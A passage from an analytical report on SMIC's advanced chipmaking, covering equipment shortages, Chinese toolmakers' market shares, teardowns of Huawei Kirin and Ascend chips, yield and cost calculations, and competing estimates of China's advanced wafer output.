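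A line can run only as fast as its scarcest type of machine allows. A fab with scanners for 10,000 wafers a month but deposition machines for 6,000 can make only 6,000. Zhao did not say which machines were missing or whether any were for advanced lines. If "key equipment" meant scanners, the remark fits the rush to import the NXT:1980i. The remark also fits the American controls, which bar the sale of etching, deposition and inspection tools to SMIC's advanced fabs while the Dutch government still licenses some scanners.

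CSIS's account is compatible with Zhao's. The machines from SiEn, Pengxinxu and Dongguan may have completed the existing line at SN2 in early 2025, while the lines SMIC planned for 2026 needed new sets of tools. SMIC could not count on finding another stock of unused American tools inside China.

By mid-2026 the shortage had not stopped SMIC's overall expansion. In the first half of the year the company added capacity equal to about 17,000 12-inch wafers a month, slightly behind the pace needed to add 40,000 in the full year. Delays that mainly affected advanced lines would not show up in that total.

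### Where Chinese machines can take over

Chinese fabs can fill some of the gaps with domestic tools. Domestic toolmakers supplied less than 10 percent of the equipment sold in the country in 2021 and more than 25 percent in 2026, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that the Hindustan Times published in December. For 2023, CSIS calculated a share of 9.6 percent, while Bernstein estimated 15 percent. These shares cover tools for every kind of chip, and CSIS found in 2024 that Chinese toolmakers were selling almost entirely to older production lines.

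Market shares by type of machine are more useful for judging a 7 nm line. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated world market shares from the revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights, and its figures for the main deposition and etching machines are below. Chemical vapour deposition grows a film from reacting gases, and physical vapour deposition knocks atoms off a solid target, which then settle on the wafer.

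| Type of machine | American share, 2024 | Chinese share, 2019 | Chinese share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etch | 59 percent | About 2 percent | 11 percent |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 78 percent | About 1 percent | 7 percent |
| Physical vapour deposition | 86 percent | About 1 percent | 10 percent |
| All deposition | 61 percent | 2 percent | 7 percent |

Naura of Beijing and AMEC of Shanghai each had about 5 percent of the dry etch market. Naura also accounted for nearly all the Chinese gains in physical vapour deposition, while Piotech led the gains in chemical vapour deposition. In polishing, Hwatsing lifted China's share from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, and it lists SMIC among its customers.

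Chinese companies had less than 1 percent of the ALD market in 2024, with no gain since 2019, which is a serious weakness for fabs that rely on spacers. Inspection is not among the six categories in which CSET found that China had gained share, and CSIS's sources described a shortage of inspection tools among the problems at SN2. These two gaps affect the 7 nm process more than a national average would suggest.

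CSET warns that market shares can lag behind what companies can do. Its data also leave out machines that a group builds only for its own use, which could include some from Huawei's network. Chinese machines are cheaper than foreign ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor production equipment makers set sales records*, so a 10 percent share of revenue could mean more than 10 percent of the machines. But Tom's Hardware judged that Chinese machines lagged behind the best American and Japanese ones.

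In a sign of progress, Naura was testing its etching tools on SMIC's 7 nm line after SMIC had used them successfully at 14 nm, according to Fintool's summary of a Reuters report. A test does not prove that the tools perform as well as Lam's over thousands of wafers, but toolmakers need such trials to improve, because engineers find faults by running machines at high volume and the toolmaker can then correct them.

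Foreign machines can slow that learning. CSIS suggested that the rush to stockpile imports had temporarily reduced demand for Chinese equipment. The Select Committee makes a related argument for much broader controls, saying that if governments block only a few types of machine, Chinese companies can replace those first and the others one at a time, with help from fabs that still run on imports. It says blocking everything would force them to replace every type at once. But fabs that can't buy foreign machines have a stronger reason to work with Chinese suppliers, so broader controls could speed up the development of Chinese equipment even as they cut chip output.

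Chinese toolmakers still depend on foreign suppliers. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the committee, so restrictions on parts could delay a Chinese etcher even if its design were good enough for 7 nm.

The Chinese government has been pushing fabs to buy half their equipment from domestic companies. A fab could probably meet most of that target with Chinese etching, cleaning and polishing machines while still importing its ALD and inspection tools.

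## What chips taken apart show about SMIC's processes

To learn what Chinese fabs can make with the machines they have bought, research firms buy Huawei's phones, laptops and AI accelerators, take out the processors and measure them. TechInsights, a Canadian company, has done this for years and sells the detailed results to subscribers. SemiAnalysis has since built its own laboratory in Oregon and published its first teardown as *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).

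### How a teardown works

Analysts first read the marks on a chip's package and X-ray it to see how the pieces inside fit together. They then remove the packaging and photograph the bare piece of silicon, called the die, to measure its area and see the layout of its processor cores.

Transistors are far too small for an optical microscope, so the lab examines thin slices of the die with an electron microscope. A slice across the fins shows them and the even-numbered wiring layers, while a slice at right angles to it shows the transistor gates and the odd-numbered layers. The lab can also identify the chemical elements in a slice from the X-rays they give off. Ahmad and Wagner needed this method when one of their slices showed unfamiliar rows of three and five fins. They took it for an unusual type of logic, but they had cut through a block of memory beside the graphics processor.

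The analysts then compare the measured pitches with those of known processes. Two foundries may use the same pitch for one layer by chance, but they are much less likely to match on the fins, gates and every wiring layer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and reconstructs the full set of masks for SMIC's N+3 process.

A teardown is strong evidence that a process exists and that the foundry can make sellable chips with it. It is poor evidence of yield, because every chip in a shop has already passed its tests, however many others failed. A lab also can't work out from a few phones how many chips SMIC made or how much it spent on them.

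An electron microscope also does not show what kind of light printed a pattern. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they did not attribute any layer to EUV, even on a TSMC chip whose process uses it. The conclusion that SMIC prints its finest layers with DUV therefore depends partly on SMIC having no EUV machines.

It may also become harder to tell which foundry made a chip. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali at the government's direction. If so, chips from the two companies would have very similar dimensions. The licensing could also explain how Huali reached 7 nm, which Reuters could not establish.

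### N+2 and the phone chip of 2023

The 7 nm chips that SMIC sold in 2022 came from a process called N+1. Its successor, N+2, drew much more attention in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone and TechInsights examined its processor, the Kirin 9000s. The die measured 107 mm², 2 percent larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process. Various characteristics of the die pointed to SMIC. Its circuitry was too fine for SMIC's 14 nm process and too coarse for 5 nm, and the pitches of the gates, fins and lowest wires matched a 7 nm process.

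Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called N+2 a true 7 nm process in terms of density. They also found that a small Arm processor core in the Kirin had about the same speed and power use as the same core in a Qualcomm chip that Samsung made on a newer, 4 nm-class process. They attributed SMIC's good result partly to the poor yield of Samsung's process.

For the next two years, rumours overstated SMIC's progress. Many observers expected Huawei's Mate 70 phones to contain a 6 nm chip, but TechInsights found a 7 nm one, according to PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*. In 2025 a Huawei folding laptop was rumoured to contain a 5 nm processor, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) again identified the process as SMIC's 7 nm N+2.

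### N+3 and the 5 nm label

The Kirin 9030, used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, was the first N+3 chip to reach customers. TechInsights identified it in December 2025, and Ahmad and Wagner later published detailed measurements of it. For comparison, they also took apart the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor designed by Taiwan's MediaTek. TSMC makes the Helio G99 on N6, whose pitches are much the same as N7's.

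The table gives the reported figures for N+3 and N6. The N+2 figures are calculated backwards from the reported shrinkage. The local wiring layers are those closest to the transistors, numbered upwards from 0. Cell height is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build logic.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of wiring layer 0 | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of wiring layer 1 | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
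| Pitch of wiring layer 2 | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | About 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The last row uses a standard density measure that weights a simple logic gate at 60 percent and a larger circuit that stores one bit at 40 percent. It describes the densest logic the process allows, and many areas of real chips are less dense.

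N+3's wiring shows how close SMIC is working to its scanners' limits. Double patterning halves the NXT:1980i's minimum pitch of 76 nm to 38 nm, the pitch of N+3's layer 1. Layer 0, at 32.5 nm, is too fine for double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found that its wires alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm, as they would after quadruple patterning, which N6 does not need for any of its wires. The fins are also consistent with quadruple patterning, from a printed pitch of 128 nm to a final pitch of about 32 nm.

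SMIC also gained density from layout changes that other chipmakers had already used. On N+3, unlike N6, the electrical contact to each gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side, which makes the cell shorter. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower than N6's, with a height about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times. These measurements come from a handful of slices, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

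N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6. Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's 5 nm process, which has a 28 nm metal pitch, at about 138 million transistors per mm², so N+3 is around 18 percent less dense. Its density is a little less than halfway between those of SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's 5 nm process. TechInsights also judged N+3 short of 5 nm, although a week later, in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), it described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm-class technology.

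N+3's density therefore does not justify the 5 nm label. Two competing laboratories measured the chip and reached the same conclusion, and SemiAnalysis calls N+3 the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm technology. "6 nm-class" would be a fair description. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to have a true 5 nm chip by 2025 or 2026, and thought it could fit more than 130 million transistors per mm² without EUV. N+3 arrived within that period but fell well short of that density.

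Comparing wire spacing makes SMIC look further ahead than it is. N+3's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, which are spaced 36 nm apart, but Tom's Hardware explains that this does not make N+3 competitive with 18A, the much newer process Intel uses. The tightest wires only connect transistors within a cell, and Intel doesn't need to crowd the wires on the front of the chip because it has moved the power supply to the back.

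According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs much like an Android flagship from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core delivers 20 percent more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of this gap comes from the design of Huawei's cores and part from the process, but a teardown can't show exactly how much each contributes.

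SMIC could match TSMC's 5 nm density with a future process that Ahmad and Wagner call N+4. They estimate it would need a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm. Layer 2 would then probably have to shrink to about 35 nm and need quadruple patterning, as would layer 1 unless SMIC gave up some routing flexibility. They consider each change plausible but expect the whole step to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3.

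### A phone chip in two layers

In September 2026 Huawei unveiled the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two layers of silicon (TechNode, 2026). Huawei calls its stacking method LogicFolding and presents it as a way to raise density without a finer manufacturing process.

Photographs of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro by the chip analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm (about 120.65 mm²), according to ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. One die holds the computing logic and the other holds memory. ITHome also quotes a social media user who concluded from the photographs that SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. No pitch measurements have been published, so this identification is much weaker than those for the Kirin 9000s and 9030. If it is correct, the chip combines dies made on SMIC's existing processes in a new way.

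Huawei says the design raises density by 55 percent, from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per mm². The starting figure is for the Kirin 9030 Pro, whose process Ahmad and Wagner put at 113 million, so Huawei evidently counts differently. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers over the chip's footprint, so 238 million is an average of 119 million per layer, less than its figure for the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro.

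The photographs also suggest a more modest design than the name LogicFolding implies. Ahmad and Wagner describe LogicFolding as splitting a single block of logic between two dies to shorten the wires that limit its speed, and contrast it with AMD's V-Cache, which puts extra memory above or below a processor. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* compares the new Kirin to V-Cache after a separate teardown by Geekerwan, and the split that Kurnal photographed fits that comparison. Huawei might still divide some smaller circuits between the dies.

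Huawei puts the stacked chip only in its most expensive phones. The standard Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro a Kirin 9035. That could be because the stacked chip is expensive or in short supply, or because Huawei wants to give buyers a reason to pay more.

### Who made the Ascend chips

It was much harder to establish who made Huawei's AI accelerators. The original Ascend 910 had a 456 mm² main die from TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Its successor, the 910B, has a 665.61 mm² die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The article repeats the common belief that SMIC made the 910B die and suggests it may be larger because SMIC's process is less dense.

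Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported in October 2024 that a TechInsights teardown had found a 910B chip made by TSMC, citing people familiar with the teardown. A year later, TechInsights announced that it had also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, which contains two dies. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the samples' memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die in the 910C was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. This nearly confirms the finding, since TSMC could check the design against its own records.

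TechInsights has not published the measurements behind its attribution to TSMC, but the two foundries' processes are easy to tell apart under a microscope. SMIC's N+2 has a gate pitch of 63 nm and a layer 1 pitch of 42 nm, or three wires for every two gates. On TSMC's N6, both pitches are 57 nm, so there is one wire per gate. This ratio alone is not enough to identify the foundry, because TSMC has also used the three-to-two arrangement on some processes, including N7+. Cell height and the pitches of other layers would help. heise's *Surprise* notes that TechInsights had been able to attribute the Kirin 9000S clearly to SMIC.

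Notebookcheck reports that Huawei obtained the TSMC dies through a shell company, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them. Huawei could use the same die in either accelerator. SemiAnalysis says Huawei's 2025 production combined dies from TSMC and SMIC, so a 910C in a data centre could contain either kind. Teardowns can't show the proportions, because the labs examined only a few chips and Huawei could have shipped dies from the two foundries at different times or to different customers.

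The physical evidence is therefore weaker for SMIC's AI chips than for its phone chips. TechInsights traced both Ascend models to TSMC, so the belief that SMIC also makes 7 nm Ascend dies in volume comes mainly from industry sources. The 665.61 mm² figure may describe a TSMC die. SMIC's version would need a different layout to suit its pitches, and its area could differ somewhat.

Huawei should become more dependent on SMIC as the stock runs out. According to a 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, which SMIC makes on N+3. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

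### Yield depends on the size of the chip

Published yields for SMIC's advanced processes range from below 20 percent to 70 percent, often with no chip size attached. Yet size makes an enormous difference. If flaws fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips that escape them is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the area and defect density must use the same unit of area, usually square centimetres. Suppose a fab's wafers average 0.14 defects per cm². A 1 cm² chip then averages 0.14 defects, and 87 percent of such chips have none. A 5 cm² chip averages 0.7 defects, and about half of such chips have none.

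Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2023 that SMIC's defect density was "allegedly" about 0.14. They had heard a few informal remarks from sources in China and acknowledged that hearsay was not enough. They added that the fins and wires in TechInsights' images looked clean and that the speed of Huawei's phones varied little from one to the next. Both observations favour a healthy process, but these chips had already passed their tests, so they are weak evidence about the ones SMIC threw away. TSMC's defect density at the time was about half the 0.14 alleged for SMIC, for both N5 and N6.

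The table shows each die's yield at 0.14 defects per cm² and the defect density at which SMIC's yield would be 20, 30 or 40 percent, both calculated with the formula.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 | Density if yield is 20% | Density if yield is 30% | Density if yield is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 1.07 cm² | 86% | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Kirin 9030 | About 1.4 cm² | 82% | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
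| Ascend 950 (each of two) | About 4 cm² | 57% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ascend 910B | 6.66 cm² | 39% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Each die in the Kirin 9050 Pro is about 1.2 cm² and would yield roughly 85 percent at the same defect density. If Huawei stacked the dies without testing them first, about 71 percent of the pairs would work, before any losses from bonding.

Commentators often quote yields of 30 and 40 percent for SMIC's 7 nm process, which are consistent with the "good yield" that Patel and colleagues described if the low yields refer to AI chips and their estimate of defect density is right. On a die the size of the 910B, a yield of 40 percent requires about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which matches their estimate, and a yield of 30 percent requires 0.18, which is only slightly worse. On a phone chip, the same yields would require five to eight times the defect density they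 estimated.

The assumed die size makes an even larger difference for the process that press reports call 5 nm. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports that in June 2025 an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen believed SMIC's "5.5 nm" process was still on a pilot line, with yields below 20 percent. If the test chips were the size of a Kirin 9030, that would mean more than 1.15 flaws per cm², far too many for a good phone business. If they were the size of the 910B's die, it would mean more than 0.24, which is poor but not disastrous for a new process. The estimate predates the first N+3 phone by about half a year, and foundries usually remove many flaws in that time.

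Other 5 nm yield figures are less well supported. A Korean press report copied on SemiWiki in 2025 gave an expected yield of around 30 percent for production that had not yet started. A rumour of 60 to 70 percent circulated at about the same time, but Wccftech reported that another tipster, citing a source in China, had accused the person behind the rumour of inventing it. Even if the rumoured yield were true for a 1.4 cm² phone chip, it would imply 0.25 to 0.36 defects per cm², and the yield for Ascend 950 dies would be only about 23 to 36 percent.

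Lapedus also cites the consultant Sam Wang's yield estimates for three Huawei chips, a phone processor and two AI accelerators. They range from 46 down to 25 percent on a 7 nm-class process and from 36 down to 15 percent on a 5 nm-class one. The estimates depend on Wang's assumptions rather than measurements, and they do not fit the simple formula. If the largest chip were the size of the 910B's die, a 25 percent yield would imply 0.21 flaws per cm², and a phone chip like the Kirin 9000s should then yield about 80 percent instead of 46.

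No defect density can produce Wang's range by itself, but one could if about half of all 7 nm chips also failed for reasons unrelated to their size. Some chips with no broken transistors still run too slowly or use too much power. The share that meets the speed and power limits is called parametric yield, and Patel and colleagues considered it the more important unknown. A company can raise it by accepting slower chips. If SMIC's parametric yield were as low as Wang's numbers imply, its phone chips would cost much more than a defect density of 0.14 suggests.

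The formula can also underestimate yield. Flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than a random spread would, especially when the chips are large. AI accelerator designers can also switch off a damaged core and sell the rest of the chip. People may count such a chip as either working or failed, so two honest reports of the same production line could differ.

Yield helps explain what Huawei asks SMIC to make. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis found that SMIC was using a relatively small share of its capacity for Ascend dies, because phone processors made better business sense. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 is good enough for phones but that low yields will keep it from being viable for data-centre chips, which are much larger. Huawei seems to have reached a similar judgement about size and chosen smaller dies. At 0.3 defects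 per cm², about 30 percent of 4 cm² dies would work, compared with about 14 percent of 6.66 cm² dies, so the switch would more than double the working silicon from each wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also names smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, as a way around SMIC's limits.

### What a wafer costs compared with TSMC's

Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography for a 5 nm process by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is about 30 percent of the cost of making a 5 nm wafer, so the total would rise by a little under 20 percent. According to the Korean report on SemiWiki, SMIC was expected to charge 50 percent more than TSMC for 5 nm, and Wccftech relays a tipster's claim that SMIC's costs would be 50 percent higher. Both figures may come from the same source. Both could also be consistent with the 20 percent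 estimate, which leaves out the cost of chips lost to lower yield.

Cost per working chip is the more useful comparison, and it also depends on die size. If SMIC reaches 0.14 defects per cm² on N+3 and TSMC has 0.07 on its 5 nm process, a 1.4 cm² die would yield 82 percent at SMIC and 91 percent at TSMC. If SMIC's wafers also cost 20 percent more, each working chip would cost about a third more than TSMC's. A 6.66 cm² die would yield 39 percent at SMIC and 63 percent at TSMC, and SMIC's would cost 1.9 times as much. If SMIC's yield on the large die were only 20 percent, its chip would cost 3.8 times as much.

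These ratios are for dies of equal area. N+3 is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, so the same design would need about a fifth more area. SMIC would therefore get fewer chips from each wafer and lose a larger share of them to defects.

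## Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes

China's supply of advanced chips depends on how many wafers its fabs start each month and how many chips on each wafer work. No Chinese company publishes how many wafers it starts. Estimates for 2025 from journalists' sources and from analysts at banks and research firms range from 7,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month, partly because the sources disagree and partly because they count different things.

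### The published figures

In February 2026 Nikkei's sources said China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm. They said the country aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some said Beijing wanted another 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce repeats the 2030 target without specifying whether it is monthly or yearly. Tom's Hardware treats it as monthly, which is more likely, since 500,000 a year would add only about 42,000 a month.

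SemiAnalysis's estimates are much higher. In September 2025 it estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware later quoted a SemiAnalysis figure of roughly 50,000 for 2025. Both figures cover only SMIC and exclude the plants linked to Huawei, which SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns and runs.

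Morgan Stanley counted only the SMIC wafers that carry AI chips, and estimated 7,000 a month in 2025 and at most 18,000 in 2027. Those numbers come from *中芯晶片良率太低 營收預期被大摩砍半*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times that relied on a social media user's account of the bank's report. UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025 and reported a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027.

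Goldman Sachs produced the most recent estimate, in August 2026. It expects China's supply of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow by 46 percent a year from 2025 and reach 410,000 a month in 2035, according to a report by the Hong Kong news site HK01, *中國先進製程自給率2035年料升至66%*. That growth rate implies about 9,300 wafers a month in 2025. Goldman's demand figures imply a similar number. It expects demand to grow by 17 percent a year to 619,000 wafers a month in 2035, which implies about 129,000 a month in 2025. It says China met 8 percent of that demand itself, which would be about 10,300 wafers a month.

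| Source and date | What it counts | Wafers a month in or around 2025 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's industry sources, March 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm line at one Shanghai plant | About 20,000 | Target of 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at year end | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, September 2025 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips | 7,000 | At most 18,000 in 2027 |
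| Nikkei's sources, February 2026 | All Chinese output at 7 nm and 5 nm | Below 20,000 | Targets of 100,000 in one to two years and 500,000 more by 2030 |
| UBS, February 2026 | "Advanced" fabs, possibly including 28 nm and 22 nm | 30,000 to 50,000 | 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026, target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Chinese supply at 7 nm and below | About 10,000 (calculated) | 410,000 in 2035 |

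TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column, gives a target of 70,000 N+2 wafers a month for the end of 2026. The target deserves little weight because the writer uses a pseudonym, gives no source for the figure, and describes Huawei's 15,000 wafers as 43 percent of the total, though they would be 21 percent of 70,000.

### Capacity, output and usable wafers

A line's output can fall far short of its capacity while the fab is installing machines or improving a new process. Estimates also depend on the date they cover. If SMIC went steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2025 to 45,000 at the end, its average for the year was about 32,500, and an analyst could fairly report any of these three figures.

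Goldman may also have adjusted for yield. It expects SMIC's advanced yield to be 23 percent in 2026 and to reach 75 percent by 2035. Multiplying SemiAnalysis's 45,000 wafers by 23 percent gives about 10,400, close to the 2025 figure that Goldman's growth rates imply. If Goldman was counting the equivalent of fully working wafers, the two estimates agree. HK01 calls the figure "supply" without defining it, so the match could be a coincidence. If Goldman did adjust for yield, its 2035 figure of 410,000 would require fabs to start about 547,000 wafers a month.

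The UBS estimate is also unclear about whether it counts total or added capacity. Tom's Hardware takes the 30,000 to 50,000 as China's existing capacity at 28 nm and 22 nm and below, and infers that SMIC's 7 nm lines make considerably fewer. But the bank wrote of the "combined capacity expansion of multiple 'advanced' fabs", which could mean the wafers that fabs added in 2025 and would add in 2026. That reading fits the bank's target better, because if China's total were only 50,000 to 60,000 at the end of 2026, it would have to add about 100,000 in the next year to reach the target. Under either reading, the estimate includes 28 nm lines, so it doesn't show how much 7 nm capacity exists.

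Nikkei's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. CSIS's sources put SMIC at about 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, when it was receiving more American tools. If Nikkei's figure for a year later is right, SMIC gained almost nothing from those tools. Nikkei's sources may have counted only good wafers or had old information.

Alternatively, SMIC may have had capacity for 45,000 wafers and used less than half of it. A lack of orders is an unlikely reason, because *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a queue of designers for the line. Missing tools or unsuccessful trial runs are more plausible, but if tools were missing, the lines could not have started 45,000 wafers and SemiAnalysis's figure would be too high.

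### The targets and SMIC's actual growth

SMIC planned to add capacity for about 40,000 300 mm wafers a month in 2026 across all its nodes, and by mid-year it was slightly behind that pace. At the planned rate, going from below 20,000 advanced wafers a month to the targeted 100,000 would take all of SMIC's new capacity for two years, leaving none for the older chips that made up most of its recent growth.

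If SMIC starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 wafers a month, it needs another 55,000 to reach 100,000. It could add them by the end of 2027 if more than two-thirds of its new capacity were advanced. Goldman expects something close to this, with SMIC adding 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month every year from 2026 to 2031. The Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, which would mean adding 45,000 wafers a month in one year if it started with 45,000, but only 20,000 if it started with 20,000.

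Other companies could supply part of the increase, but they were small or unproven in 2026. The Hua Hong group aimed for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that three plants for Huawei could together surpass SMIC's similar lines, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

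The 2030 target is much larger. Adding 500,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity would mean building slightly more than SMIC's entire present capacity, which is equivalent by area to about 488,000 300 mm wafers a month. TSMC makes around 1.3 million a month across old and new processes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

SMIC co-chief executive Zhao Haijun gave no figure for advanced wafers on the company's November 2026 earnings call. He said that demand for AI computing exceeded supply and that capacity would be very tight in 2027, according to UDN's *中芯國際聯合CEO趙海軍開金口 示警2027年半導體產能緊缺*. He also said that toolmakers were taking longer to deliver, which would not stop SMIC's planned expansion for 2026 but might change how much the company spent that year.

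### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI accelerator shipments provide a check on the wafer estimates. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. Some press reports gave a 2025 figure of 200,000, which SemiAnalysis considers far too low.

Huawei's accelerator shipments in China rose again in the first half of 2026, to 572,000 from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole year is 1.5 million, which is also what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. To reach that number, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. Growth to 1.5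 million would still be less than the tripling of national AI chip output that Chinese chipmakers wanted for 2026, according to the Financial Times.

Huawei's accelerator shipments up to the end of 2025 provide almost no evidence of SMIC's output, because Huawei had so many dies from TSMC. If all the accelerators apart from the two-die 910Cs were single-die 910Bs, Huawei needed about 1.97 million dies for the units it shipped in 2024 and 2025. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told CSIS roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate Huawei would have used 2.6 million dies, and SemiAnalysis puts the stock from TSMC at more than 2.9 million. Huawei could therefore have shipped all of those accelerators without any SMIC dies. It did use some, but the number can't be inferred from the shipments.

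SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026. After that, Huawei's shipments should be a much better indicator of SMIC's production.

### What the Ascend chips need from SMIC

Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. A 300 mm wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910B's, allowing for the gaps that rectangular dies leave around the edge. At the defect density that Patel and colleagues heard for SMIC, 39 percent of them would work, or about 31 per wafer. Huawei would then need about 51,000 wafers over the year, or 4,300 a month.

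That is a fifth of Nikkei's upper limit and less than a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate. A lower yield raises the number of wafers needed but does not close the gap. At a 20 percent yield Huawei would need 8,300 wafers a month, and at 10 percent it would need 16,700.

However, the target itself looks low. If every accelerator that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 had two dies, those accelerators contained 1.14 million dies, or 70 percent of the year's target. Some of those dies came from TSMC or left SMIC's fabs in 2025, since Epoch AI allows about five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator.

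Epoch AI breaks the 1.5 million units into 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of about 400 mm², and 430,000 910Cs, each with two dies of about 665 mm². A wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. If SMIC made every die at 0.14 defects per cm², the year's production would take about 5,600 wafers a month. At 0.30 defects per cm², it would take about 13,400, mainly because only 14 percent of the 910C dies would work.

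SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion, but its statement that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a month cannot be right as written. With 80 sites on each wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, even if all of them work. The wafer figure would be consistent with millions of dies a year.

### What could take up the remaining wafers

If Ascend chips need only 6,000 to 13,000 wafers a month, SMIC must either use the rest of its advanced capacity for other products or have less capacity than estimated. Phone chips are the most obvious candidate for those other products, since Huawei ships tens of millions of phones, according to Epoch AI. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030, so making 40 million working chips a year would take roughly 9,000 wafers a month at 0.14 defects per cm². The Kirin 9050 Pro uses two dies, so each phone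 with that chip needs about twice as much silicon.

Other Chinese designers also want advanced wafers. According to IDC, Alibaba's T-Head supplied 7 percent of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Together they shipped about 380,000 chips, or 760,000 a year at that rate. Cambricon shipped only about 100,000 of these. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, the company had a target of 500,000 for the full year, and its chips compete with Huawei's phone and AI chips for the same SMIC lines.

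The table adds these uses together. The number of phone chips is an assumption, and so is the size of the other designers' chips, each of which the table treats as two dies the size of a 910C's.

| Use in 2026 | Wafers a month at 0.14 defects per cm² | Wafers a month at 0.30 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 2,700 | 5,200 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | 2,800 | 8,200 |
| 40 million Huawei phone chips | 9,000 | 11,300 |
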